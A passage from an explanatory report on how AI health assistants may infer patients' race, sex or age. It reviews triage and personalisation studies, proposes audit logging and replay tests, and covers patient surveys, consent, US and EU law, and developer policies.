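To detect a gap of 2.7 points reliably, researchers would need about 2,900 independent answers per group, but this comparison had 112, from only 14 cases. A reviewer of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly argued that 960 answers do not amount to 960 separate tests if the variations barely change the answers.

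The experiment also did not test inference, because the prompt stated race for Black patients. The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that the prompt included the word "Black" for these patients and left race out for the patients the paper calls white. ChatGPT Health may have assumed that patients with no stated race were White, as two models did in the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, but Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't check.

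Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their result with the race and sex effects that Omar's team found in general-purpose models, and suggest that ChatGPT Health may have protections that the other models lack. But the two results may not conflict, because the most consistent differences in the first run of Omar's study were in mental health assessments, which the ChatGPT Health test didn't measure.

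### The dispute over the exam format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The study's prompt required the model to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much this format mattered. They used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia. In their first study, which used an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, concluded that the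 format caused the failures and that natural conversation fixed them.

They then ran the 60 original cases through six models, and the result reversed. When a patient-style message replaced the exam prompt and the models answered freely, their overall accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.7%. The revised paper withdraws the general claim that natural conversation rescues performance. For the four emergency cases, the error rate depended heavily on the format:

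| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter only | 21% |

The 50% figure is close to the original 52%, but the advice behind it was often reasonable. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The graders, which were two of the six models, often classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

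This dispute is mainly about how often chatbots miss emergencies. It matters less for the comparison by race, because both groups of patients used the same format. But a single-letter answer can't show whether the assistant explains less to one group or asks it fewer questions. The assistant also can't ask questions in this format, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT Health would ask a patient like Linda Tran about her ancestry or guess it from her name.

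Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the research team plans to test newer versions of the product and its use in languages other than English. Wong's headache experiment suggests that language is worth testing.

### Set questions on people's own accounts

A real account contains cues that no researcher wrote, such as the user's name, old conversations and saved memories. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues used such accounts in *Personalization Double Binds* to find out how much chatbots adapt to race and gender. In April and May 2025 they recruited 800 Americans, half ChatGPT users and half Gemini users, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants turned personalisation on, pasted the same 13 questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. The questions covered topics such as films, haircuts,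 cuisines, dating apps, credit cards and neighbourhoods, and none was medical.

The researchers counted how often each group received each recommendation and calculated a distance between the two sets of counts. They then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the distance each time. If the real distance was larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

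Most differences by race or gender were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also gave men and women different suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods, and there was preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. These results suggest that the chatbots had some information about gender and used it, both where it was relevant and where using it may have been unfair.

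The researchers also sent the questions directly to the models behind the two chatbots, simulating the user's identity with either a name, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller, or an added phrase, such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". With the added phrase, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of simulated Black users and 6% of simulated White users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, 200 of whom were Black, received that recommendation.

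Users could not find out what the chatbots knew by asking them. The researchers asked each chatbot whether it knew the user's name, which is easy to check:

| Situation | Chatbot said it knew the name | Chatbot said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, user had supplied a name | 154 (9 gave a wrong name) | 97 |
| ChatGPT, user had not supplied a name | 36 (15 gave a wrong name) | 113 |
| Gemini, which probably had the name | 67 (19 gave a wrong name) | 333 |

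ChatGPT said it did not know the name of 39% of the users who had entered one in its settings. The scripted conversations by Neplenbroek and colleagues suggested that asking a chatbot what it has assumed about a user's ethnicity may be just as unreliable.

Checking the saved memories is a better method, but 68% of the ChatGPT users did not know the feature existed, including 55% of those who already had memories saved. One participant found that none of their saved memories was true. Participants' shared memories included detailed health histories and information about friends and children, so a fact about someone else could end up in the user's profile.

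The study included only Black and White Americans, mostly aged 25 to 44, so it cannot show how chatbots treat Asian users like Tran or elderly patients. With 200 Black and 200 White users per chatbot, it could have missed modest differences. The version of ChatGPT tested ran on GPT-4o mini, an older model, and relied mainly on saved memories, whereas later versions can draw on a user's full conversation history.

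### Health conversations from real accounts

The closest evidence on medical use comes from donated ChatGPT histories. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who reported their age and gender. They identified 15,555 health conversations and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies. The data do not include race.

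Gemini rated between 21% and 26% of health conversations in each country as high-risk. The rates for men and women were statistically indistinguishable in India, Brazil and Pakistan, but in Nigeria Gemini rated 27.7% of women's conversations as high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Age made little difference in any country.

That gap does not show that ChatGPT guessed the user's gender and gave women worse advice. The topic of a conversation predicted risk much better than the user's demographics. Nigerian women asked about a dependent, such as a child, in 11% of their health conversations, compared with 1% for men. Advice that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for an infant, so this difference may explain part of the gap.

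The researchers then gave Gemini a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness, and asked it to rate the replies again. They could do this for 5,657 conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because fasting or heavy lifting may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

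Conversations from users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those from users aged 18 to 25. In Brazil, 22.8% of women's conversations became high-risk, compared with 12.0% of men's. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute these differences to what people disclose, since older users and, in most of the countries, women mention more illnesses, medicines and distress. Any demographic details in the summaries could also have influenced Gemini's ratings and caused part of the difference.

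If the researchers' explanation is right, a group can receive less safe advice even when the assistant treats everyone the same. In the high-risk conversations they examined, users had usually already told ChatGPT the fact that made its advice unsafe. ChatGPT needed to use that fact, and guessing the user's age or gender would have been a poor substitute.

These results are ratings by a language model, not measurements of harm. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific problem in every one, but nobody checked how many risky replies Gemini had missed. The participants were paid crowdworkers, so they may not be typical of patients in their countries.

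### Scribes and other hospital systems

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real clinics, including one that covered about 2.5 million consultations. None reported results by language or demographic group. Ekstrom chose the studies as illustrations and did not attempt a complete review, and some hospitals may have run unpublished checks.

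The design of these studies explains much of the gap. Most measured how long doctors spent on notes and how satisfied they were. Five of the six had no data on individual patients, and the sixth had only some patient interviews. Researchers who record only one average per doctor cannot compare results for Black and White patients, or for men and women.

An AI scribe can fail some groups even if it infers nothing about them. It turns speech into text, works out who said what, and summarises the conversation. Speech recognition is less accurate for some racial and dialect groups, and later steps can add errors, such as leaving out a warning symptom or attributing a relative's words to the patient. Ekstrom points out that there is no direct evidence yet that finished notes are worse for these groups. She proposes auditing each step separately, starting with the rate of misheard words by language,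 accent and dialect. Hospitals would need to include extra consultations with interpreters, because a random sample may contain too few.

An audit should also look for inferred attributes. If a note describes the patient as "an elderly Hispanic woman", the auditor can check whether those details came from the conversation, the record or neither.

Some systems question patients before an appointment and estimate how soon they need care. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that evaluations rarely account for patients who speak a dialect, use several languages or have limited English. Studies of telephone and digital triage suggest worse outcomes for people on low incomes, ethnic minorities and displaced people, but there are few figures. Reporting results separately by age and by ethnicity may also miss problems that affect patients with a combination of characteristics, such as older people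 from an ethnic minority who speak little English.

When a tool drafts replies to patients' messages or summarises their records, a clinician usually reads the text first, so a hospital should compare both the drafts and the final versions across demographic groups. If drafts recommend fewer appointments for one group but clinicians correct them, patients avoid harm as long as clinicians keep checking. Comparing only the final replies would miss the difference in the drafts.

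### Why simulations and field results disagree

Simulations that state the user's race show how a model responds when given that information. Field studies measure the average effect across users, including many whose race the model has not inferred or has inferred incorrectly.

If a guess has the same effect on everyone, the relationship is:

gap between groups = effect of the guess × (a − b)

Here a is the share of a group's members whom the assistant correctly infers to be in the group, and b is the share of other users whom it wrongly infers to be in it. Suppose an assistant recommends a same-day appointment to 30% of users it infers are Black and 50% of all other users, an effect of 20 points. If a is 30% for Black users and b is 5% for White users, then 44% of Black users and 49% of White users get the recommendation, a gap of 5 points. A simulation that states each user's race sets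 a to 100% and b to 0%, so it shows the full 20-point gap.

Researchers would need about 1,600 users per group to detect the 5-point gap reliably. A study with 200 per group, like Wang's, would probably miss it, even though an assistant with millions of users would be treating hundreds of thousands of them unfairly. The average also doesn't show who is affected. In this example, 70% of Black users are unaffected, while the other 30%, along with 5% of White users, are 20 points less likely to get the recommendation.

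The wording of the simulated cue also matters. A user who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" before asking for a film recommendation is asking the chatbot to take race into account, so a stereotyped answer doesn't show what the chatbot would do unprompted. Companies also add instructions and memories that change how their products behave. When Wang and colleagues sent the dating question directly to GPT-4o mini, it recommended no apps designed for queer or Black users, but ChatGPT recommended such apps to some of its real users. Those recommendations often didn't fit the user. Only two of the 60 people to whom ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, identified as queer men.

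Field studies can also find differences between groups that arise only because the groups ask about different things. The presence or absence of a gap in field data therefore does not prove whether an assistant inferred an attribute.

Researchers would need to know who uses health chatbots and what they ask before they could predict real effects from simulations. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) analysed 18,707 questions from six widely used tests of consumer health AI and found gaps in how the tests represent demographic groups. People who use AI for health advice are disproportionately young, uninsured or from racial and ethnic minorities, so a test built around a typical patient may not represent many of them.

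### What a health system would have to log

To detect that an assistant used an inferred attribute, a health system needs to know what the assistant could see, what the patient had stated, and whether the advice would have been different without the cue. Ordinary medical records contain little of this. The system would have to log:

| Information | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Everything the model read, including hidden instructions, saved memories and parts of the medical record | Which identity cues were available |
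| The model's version and settings | Whether a change in advice followed an update |
| Whether each attribute was stated by the patient, came from a record, or was absent | Whether the assistant could have known the attribute without guessing |
| The patient's own description, collected separately and hidden from the assistant | Differences between groups and wrong guesses |
| The full answer, including any questions and conditions | Differences that a single urgency rating would hide |
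| The clinician's changes and what happened to the patient | Whether the advice affected care |

Logs can show that advice is related to identity, but to find the cause, the health system would have to replay conversations with the identity cue changed. Suppose Linda Tran's message led the assistant to recommend a diabetes test. An auditor could submit it 50 times as written and 50 times with her surname changed to Miller, both in the message and in saved memories and records. If the assistant recommends the test in 40 of the original runs and 10 of the changed ones, the surname affected the advice. The auditor could submit the original another 50 times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

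This experiment still doesn't prove that the assistant formed a belief about Tran's ancestry, because it might have responded directly to the surname. A health system that runs its own open model could also examine the model's internal signals. A system that buys a commercial product usually can't do this, and it would need the vendor to disclose the hidden instructions and memories and keep old versions available for replays. Wang and colleagues call on companies to give researchers and regulators similar information, including system prompts and how their products use memory.

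The auditor should not rely on the assistant's explanation of its reasons, because ChatGPT and Gemini were often wrong about whether they knew a user's name. A demographic term in the explanation is a reason to investigate, but an explanation without one is weak evidence that the attribute played no part.

Logging also creates a privacy risk because it collects the kind of sensitive information that Wang and colleagues found in saved memories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that profiles used for safety checks could stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. For an audit, a health system could run the replay soon after the conversation and record only the size of the change in advice, the type of cue and the patient's group. It would need to keep full conversations only for a small sample, so auditors could check that the replays worked.

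## What patients want, and what consent and the law require

Whether an assistant should ask Linda Tran about her ancestry depends partly on how much she would mind the question. Surveys show which uses of race, sex and age people accept and how much they care about being asked first, though they don't measure how much people mind the question itself. Some privacy laws also require a company to get consent before acting on a guess about a person's ethnicity or health.

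### What people want a chatbot to adapt to

Alongside their study of real accounts, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 of 60 questions and ticked those for which they wanted automatic personalisation, which the survey defined as tailoring that the user had not asked for, based on what the chatbot knew or had inferred about them.

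Participants wanted personalisation for 41.1% of health questions, in the middle of a range from 29.7% for technology to 56.5% for travel. They were more willing to have subjective questions personalised (47.7%) than objective ones (33.8%). That preference could disadvantage them in medicine, because the answers to some questions that sound objective, such as whether a creatinine result is normal, depend on age and sex.

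Many people who want a personalized answer don't want it based on race. When asked in the survey which characteristics the chatbot should consider, Black participants chose race for 16.7% of questions and White participants chose it for 11.1%. Women chose gender for 23.0% and men for 19.9%. These figures cover all 60 questions, so they don't show how many people would want race considered in a health answer.

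Black participants and women also worried more about what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White participants | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

The question about generic answers was leading because participants were first told that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated, and Asian or White, and that default answers may target those users. The question about stereotypes had no such introduction, so the gaps in the last column are better evidence.

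Wang and colleagues call this a personalisation double bind, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. A Black user who turns personalisation on risks stereotyped answers, and one who turns it off gets answers written for someone else. The first risk is direct discrimination, treating people differently because of their group, and the second is indirect discrimination, treating everyone alike in a way that serves one group worse. Tran faces the first if the assistant guesses her ancestry and the second if it ignores her ancestry.

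The dilemma is worst when the only control is a switch for all personalisation. A medical assistant can ease it by asking for one fact for one purpose, though the patient still has to trust that the answer won't be used or shared beyond that purpose. Wang and colleagues also suggest shifting some of the discomfort onto the majority by making default answers less tailored to them. An assistant does this when it gives everyone both BMI cut-offs, which adds a few seconds of reading for people who don't need the second one.

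People's settings don't reliably reflect these worries. More than half of every group said they would turn on each of four kinds of personalisation, including one that used whatever the company knew about them. In the study of real accounts, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would keep using its memory, but only 26% still wanted to after seeing their personalised answers. For Gemini, the share fell from 92% to 27%. The survey offered in advance to show participants how to turn memory off, which may have encouraged some to do so.

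The chatbot's apparent race also affected how much personalisation participants wanted. Some participants saw a chatbot called Kate with a White woman's face, and others saw one called Imani with a Black woman's face. Black participants wanted more race-based personalisation from Kate, and White participants wanted more from Imani. One explanation Wang and colleagues offer is that people treat the face as a sign of whom the company designed the product for. If so, the name and face a hospital gives its assistant may change how patients react to a question about race.

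### What patients think of race in medical calculations

The best evidence specific to medicine comes from *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,750 US adults conducted in September 2024 and weighted to represent the country. About 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. Hispanic (30.4%) and Black respondents (28.8%) were more likely to want race left out than Asian (17.2%) and White respondents (17.1%).

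The appealing phrase "all available information" may have drawn some people towards the first option, but a blunter question gave a similar result. Only 22% agreed that a doctor should never use their race, while about half disagreed and the rest took neither side.

Whether the doctor discusses the use of race matters more. If the doctor discussed how and why race was used, 8.3% of respondents were uncomfortable with it, compared with 31.3% if the doctor used it without asking. Among these surveys, this comparison comes closest to the choice between asking a patient and silently using a guess. It probably understates the objection to guessing, since a doctor who doesn't ask may still be using a race that the patient once wrote on a form.

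Respondents were more uncomfortable with some substitutes for race than with race itself. For a hypothetical calculator of cancer risk, 39.3% were uncomfortable with the use of income and 22.3% with the use of zip code, compared with 8.8% for race. Even fewer objected to age or sex. PREVENT, the heart disease calculator that dropped race, can use a patient's zip code, so patients won't necessarily find a race-free equation less intrusive.

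A January 2026 survey, *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*, had similar results. Of its 994 participants, who lived in 43 countries, 87.9% were comfortable with the use of race or ethnicity if a clinician explained it. For calculators of lung function, kidney function and heart disease risk, 40% to 48% preferred a race-specific version and 17% to 28% a race-free one. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and their median age was 32, so they were younger than most patients with lung, kidney or heart disease.

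In the same survey, the share of participants who disagreed that a calculator's racial and ethnic categories represented them well ranged from 22% for the fracture calculator to 43% for the heart disease calculator. Someone can accept the use of ancestry in principle and still find that none of the categories fits them, and a system that chooses a category for them will have the same problem.

Interviews with patients gave a different result from the national survey. In *Patients' Perspectives on Race and the Use of Race-Based Algorithms* (2023), Schmidt, Shohet and colleagues interviewed 23 patients at a Boston hospital that serves many people on low incomes. Fifteen of the patients identified as Black or African American. Most did not know that clinical equations had used race, and most rejected the practice when they learned of it. Many described deep mistrust of the health system. The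 sample is too small to represent the country, but these patients were discussing actual equations with a known history, whereas the national survey asked about race in general. The two results are consistent if people trust a doctor to use race sensibly but are dismayed to learn how some equations used it.

Amaka Eneanya, the kidney specialist who described the patient who asked to be listed as White, was one of the researchers. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, she also complained that clinicians don't tell Black patients when they use race to make decisions. Diao and colleagues trace such calls for openness to at least 2019, when Eneanya co-wrote *Reconsidering the consequences of using race to estimate kidney function*.

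The survey supports the complaint. Until 2021, the standard kidney equation used race, and laboratories ran it on routine blood tests. Yet only 8.6% of US adults recalled anyone telling them that race had affected a medical decision, and even among Black respondents the figure was only 17.8%. Some of the rest may have forgotten or never had the test.

Patients may also want their ancestry taken into account, as in Tran's case. Nadia Islam of NYU Langone Health told the same workshop that Asian American communities in her research were receptive to extra diabetes screening. Critics have cited the lower BMI cut-off as potentially harmful race-based medicine, partly because it might stigmatise people. Islam replied that offering someone a test differs from applying a different diagnostic standard to them, and that researchers should ask the communities about stigma.

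Some patients want to know whenever AI is used in their care. In a Pew survey described in Becker's *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, support for disclosure ranged from 62% of Asian adults to 75% of White adults. UC San Diego Health began labelling AI-assisted messages to patients in 2025. Patients can learn from such a label that AI helped write the message, but not whether it inferred anything about them.

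### What consent to a guess would involve

Consent is simple when a patient fills in a form, because the patient decides whether to supply the fact. But a model may make a guess about Tran from her surname as soon as it processes her message, before anyone could ask her. Consent can then cover only whether the assistant uses the guess in its advice and whether it stores it.

The assistant first has to explain why the attribute matters. It can tell Tran that the BMI cut-off for a diabetes test is lower for people of Asian ancestry and that her BMI falls between the two cut-offs. Few respondents in the national survey objected to this kind of discussion of "how and why". The explanation also lets her check the reasoning, which she couldn't do if the assistant only asked for her ethnicity.

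The assistant then has to ask patients about their ancestry, and whom it asks matters as much as how. If it asked only people with Asian-sounding names, it would still be acting on a guess, and it would miss Linda Miller, the adopted woman from Vietnam. It should ask everyone whose answer could change the advice, which here means anyone with a BMI of 23 or 24 who would not otherwise qualify for a test. The question should also leave room for people with mixed or unknown ancestry.

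A patient's refusal must not lead to worse care, such as shorter answers, repeated requests or a refusal to help. The assistant can still give both BMI cut-offs, or both versions of a kidney result. Refusing will sometimes make the advice less precise, and then the assistant should say what is missing.

It would also be wrong to accept the patient's refusal and then use the surname. Honoring the refusal is hard to guarantee, because telling a model to ignore demographics often has little effect. A safer method is to remove the name and any stored profile before the model writes its advice, then replay conversations with different names to check that the advice stays the same. The model could still react to a patient's dialect, which is harder to remove.

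If Tran does answer, the system should store where the value came from along with the value. A useful entry would record that she stated her ancestry herself, when and for what purpose, and that it describes her and not a relative. An entry based on her surname should be labeled as an inference, and no later program should treat it as equal to her own statement.

Patients also need a way to correct an inferred attribute and to receive corrected versions of any advice that relied on it. If an assistant miscalculated a woman's eGFR because it inferred that she was male, she needs the recalculated result as well as a corrected record. A system can provide this only if it has recorded which attributes each answer used.

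Deleting the data may be harder than correcting it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personality vs. Personalization in AI Systems* warns that deletion may not work or may cover only some kinds of data, and that it is especially difficult once a company has used the data for training. A company can avoid that last problem by keeping its guesses about patients out of its training data.

### Why accepting the terms of service is not enough

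Accepting the terms of service at sign-up is weak evidence that users agreed to all this. The terms mention personal data, but they describe every use at once, before the user has asked anything. A person who accepts them cannot know that a surname might change the age at which an assistant suggests a diabetes test. Many users don't know that the assistant stores memories, and many participants in Wang's study changed their minds once they saw what personalisation did.

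Agreeing to one use of personal information does not mean agreeing to every other use. Under the principle that privacy scholars call contextual integrity, information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which a person shared it. Someone who mentions being Black to get better haircut advice has not agreed to the use of that fact in estimating their risk of heart disease. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a worse example, in which an AI agent includes a user's health status in a message to a work colleague.

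People often ask health questions for a relative, but accepting the terms does not give consent on the relative's behalf. A daughter may be entitled to share her father's age to get help for him, but the assistant has less reason to store it.

More detailed settings would not fully solve this. Wang and colleagues asked participants to write instructions about when a chatbot should personalise. The most common request, from 22%, was to leave work topics alone, and many answers were too vague to follow. The instructions also didn't always match participants' earlier choices on individual questions. People seem to judge specific uses better than general rules, which is a reason to ask them when the attribute matters.

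### When the question itself deters people

Asking patients about their race, sex or income also has drawbacks. Some will suspect that their answers will be used against them, and the Boston interviews suggest that this suspicion is strongest among people who have experienced racism in health care. A question about birthplace may frighten a patient who worries about immigration enforcement. A transgender patient may feel challenged by a question about sex.

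The national survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters for Tran. Suppose the 17.2% of Asian respondents who want race left out all declined to state their ancestry, and the assistant gave them the general advice. Asking would then gain 83% of 40, or about 33 cases per 10,000 patients on the earlier scale, against 30 for acting on the surname. If people declined as often as Hispanic respondents wanted race left out, asking would gain about 28, slightly less than acting on the surname. Giving both cut-offs to those who decline would recover most of the lost cases, since they could still find out that they qualify.

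That comparison also makes guessing look better than it is, because patients cannot object to something they don't know about. If nearly a third of people dislike having their race used without being asked, a company that guesses silently will see no sign of this in its usage figures until a journalist or researcher exposes the practice. It would then risk losing the trust even of users whose advice the guesses had never changed.

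Questions are least burdensome when they are rare and specific. "Do you have family from East, South or Southeast Asia?" is easier to answer than a question about race, and closer to the information needed to apply the diabetes guideline. In the national survey, 38% of adults said health care staff mostly or always asked about their race, so many patients have been asked before, though often on a form that gave no reason.

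### The US rule on decision support tools

In the United States, the main anti-discrimination law for health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and many insurers. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new rule under it that includes a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (§ 92.210).

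According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, the definition of these tools covers anything used to support clinical decisions, from software to paper flowcharts for triage. It therefore includes a language model that helps a hospital's doctors make those decisions. Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected attribute as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

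The rule allows hospitals to use tools that take race into account, but requires them to identify those tools and manage the risk. This suits a race-corrected equation, where race is a visible term, but it works poorly for inferred attributes. An assistant can infer race from a patient's name and message without having a field called "race", so a hospital that looks only for such fields would miss it. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a hospital can't know whether it complies unless it tests the assistant with changed names.

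The Section 1557 rule is usually less likely to cover a consumer chatbot, because its developer may receive no federal health money. The same model could therefore be covered when a hospital provides it but not when a patient uses it independently at home.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi narrowed the protection by striking down the parts of the 2024 rule that treated discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions. HHS said it would keep enforcing the rule on race, colour, national origin, age, disability and the remaining forms of sex discrimination. A patient who gets worse advice because an assistant guessed that they were transgender can no longer rely on the provisions the court removed.

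The second change may matter more for inferred race. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, even if no one intended it. HHS will now look for intentional discrimination and treat statistical gaps only as one kind of evidence of it. The announcement doesn't mention Section 1557, but that law takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may weaken it too.

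The harm from an inferred attribute is usually unintended. No one at a hospital decides that patients called Jamal should get different advice, and any difference found by comparing advice across patient names would be mainly a statistical disparity. But someone deliberately chooses to put a race term in an equation, and investigators can read the equation. Federal enforcement is therefore now better suited to open uses of race than to hidden ones, even though patients can see and question only the open ones.

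It is uncertain how actively HHS will apply § 92.210. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, HHS removed several compliance resources from its website and reorganised its staff as the compliance date approached, which made its intentions less clear. The department still uses Section 1557. HHS (2026) announced in September that Duke's medical school had violated it and Title VI, but that case concerned student admissions, not clinical tools.

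### European law on inferred data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, among other things. Processing these data generally requires explicit consent or another listed exception. One exception covers medical care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, so a hospital often doesn't need consent. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public usually can't rely on that exception.

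The EU's highest court has applied this protection to inferences. A 2022 case concerned a Lithuanian law that made officials publish their partners' names online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court ruled that data indirectly revealing such facts get the same protection as a direct statement. In a 2023 case against Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was seeking it. On that reasoning, a company that derives Tran's ethnicity from her surname is processing sensitive data even if she took the name by marriage.

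Taken literally, this could cover almost every list of surnames, and it is unclear how it applies to a signal inside a language model that nobody writes down. It applies much more clearly to a stored note that a user is "probably Vietnamese", which the user could demand a copy of and have corrected. The GDPR also requires consent to be specific and informed, so a general acceptance of terms is not enough.

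Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned using AI to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation based on biometric data, such as measurements of a face. Inferring a patient's race from their voice could fall under the ban, but inferring it from their surname would not, because a name isn't biometric. Neither the ban nor the GDPR's list of sensitive data includes age or sex, so companies can infer these under the ordinary rules for personal data.

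### State privacy laws in the United States

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It lets them use patients' records for treatment without asking each time, and it generally doesn't cover a chatbot that a patient uses directly. Some states have filled part of that gap, and three of them deal explicitly with inferences:

| State | Inferences covered | What the company must do |
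|---|---|---|
| Washington | Health information derived from other data, including by machine learning | Get consent, unless it needs the data for a service the person requested |
| Colorado | Signs of race or ethnicity, health conditions, religion, sexual orientation or citizenship | Get consent, or use the inference only for an obvious purpose, delete it within 24 hours and not share it |
| California | Inferences used to build a profile of a person | Disclose them on request and correct errors |

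The differences matter in Tran's case. In Washington, a guess about her ancestry is not health information in itself, but it arguably becomes so when the assistant uses it to rate her risk of diabetes. The company might reply that it needed the guess to give the advice she requested, but that argument would be weak if it could have asked her. Under Washington's law, accepting general terms of use also does not count as consent.

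Colorado's rule fits the problem best because it directly covers a guess about a patient's ethnicity. An assistant could use the guess in a single conversation without her consent if the purpose was obvious to her and the assistant deleted the guess within a day. It would need her consent to save "Asian" to its memory for next month's questions. The purpose probably isn't obvious if the assistant doesn't mention the guess, since few people expect a surname to affect medical advice.

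California law focuses less on restricting these guesses than on letting people find out about them. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a person's right to see their data includes inferences a company generated itself. This right is useful for stored profiles but offers little against a guess that exists only while the model is writing an answer. Europe's right of access has the same limit. All three states largely exempt records that HIPAA already protects, so a patient's rights can depend on whether the assistant belongs to a hospital.

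### What developers have committed to

Developers' published policies deal with guesses about people in three ways. The first is to limit what an assistant may say about someone. In its 2024 *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI described training the model to refuse when a user asks it to infer a speaker's race, occupation or sexual preference from a recording. The model could comment on an accent if it hedged. This stops the model from labeling a stranger at a user's request, but it doesn't govern whether the model gives a speaker different medical advice because of their voice.

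OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to discriminate based on demographic details unless those details are legally and directly relevant. Ancestry is directly relevant to Tran's question, so the passage appears to permit its use, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant must ask her first. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models bars companies that build on Claude from using it for illegal discrimination against users. It also tells Claude to adjust its answers if there are signs that it is talking to a child, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age from inconclusive evidence.

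The third kind restricts what customers may build. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to infer people's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, much as the AI Act does. Neither rule covers inferences from a person's name or writing style.

These passages don't cover telling patients about inferences, which patients in the surveys cared about most. An assistant could refuse to name Tran's ethnicity when she asked, avoid illegal discrimination and analyse no biometric data, yet still recommend a test because of her surname without telling her why. OpenAI comes closer to a full commitment on age, since users learn of the guess and can contest it. Neither company describes a similar procedure for ethnicity in these documents.
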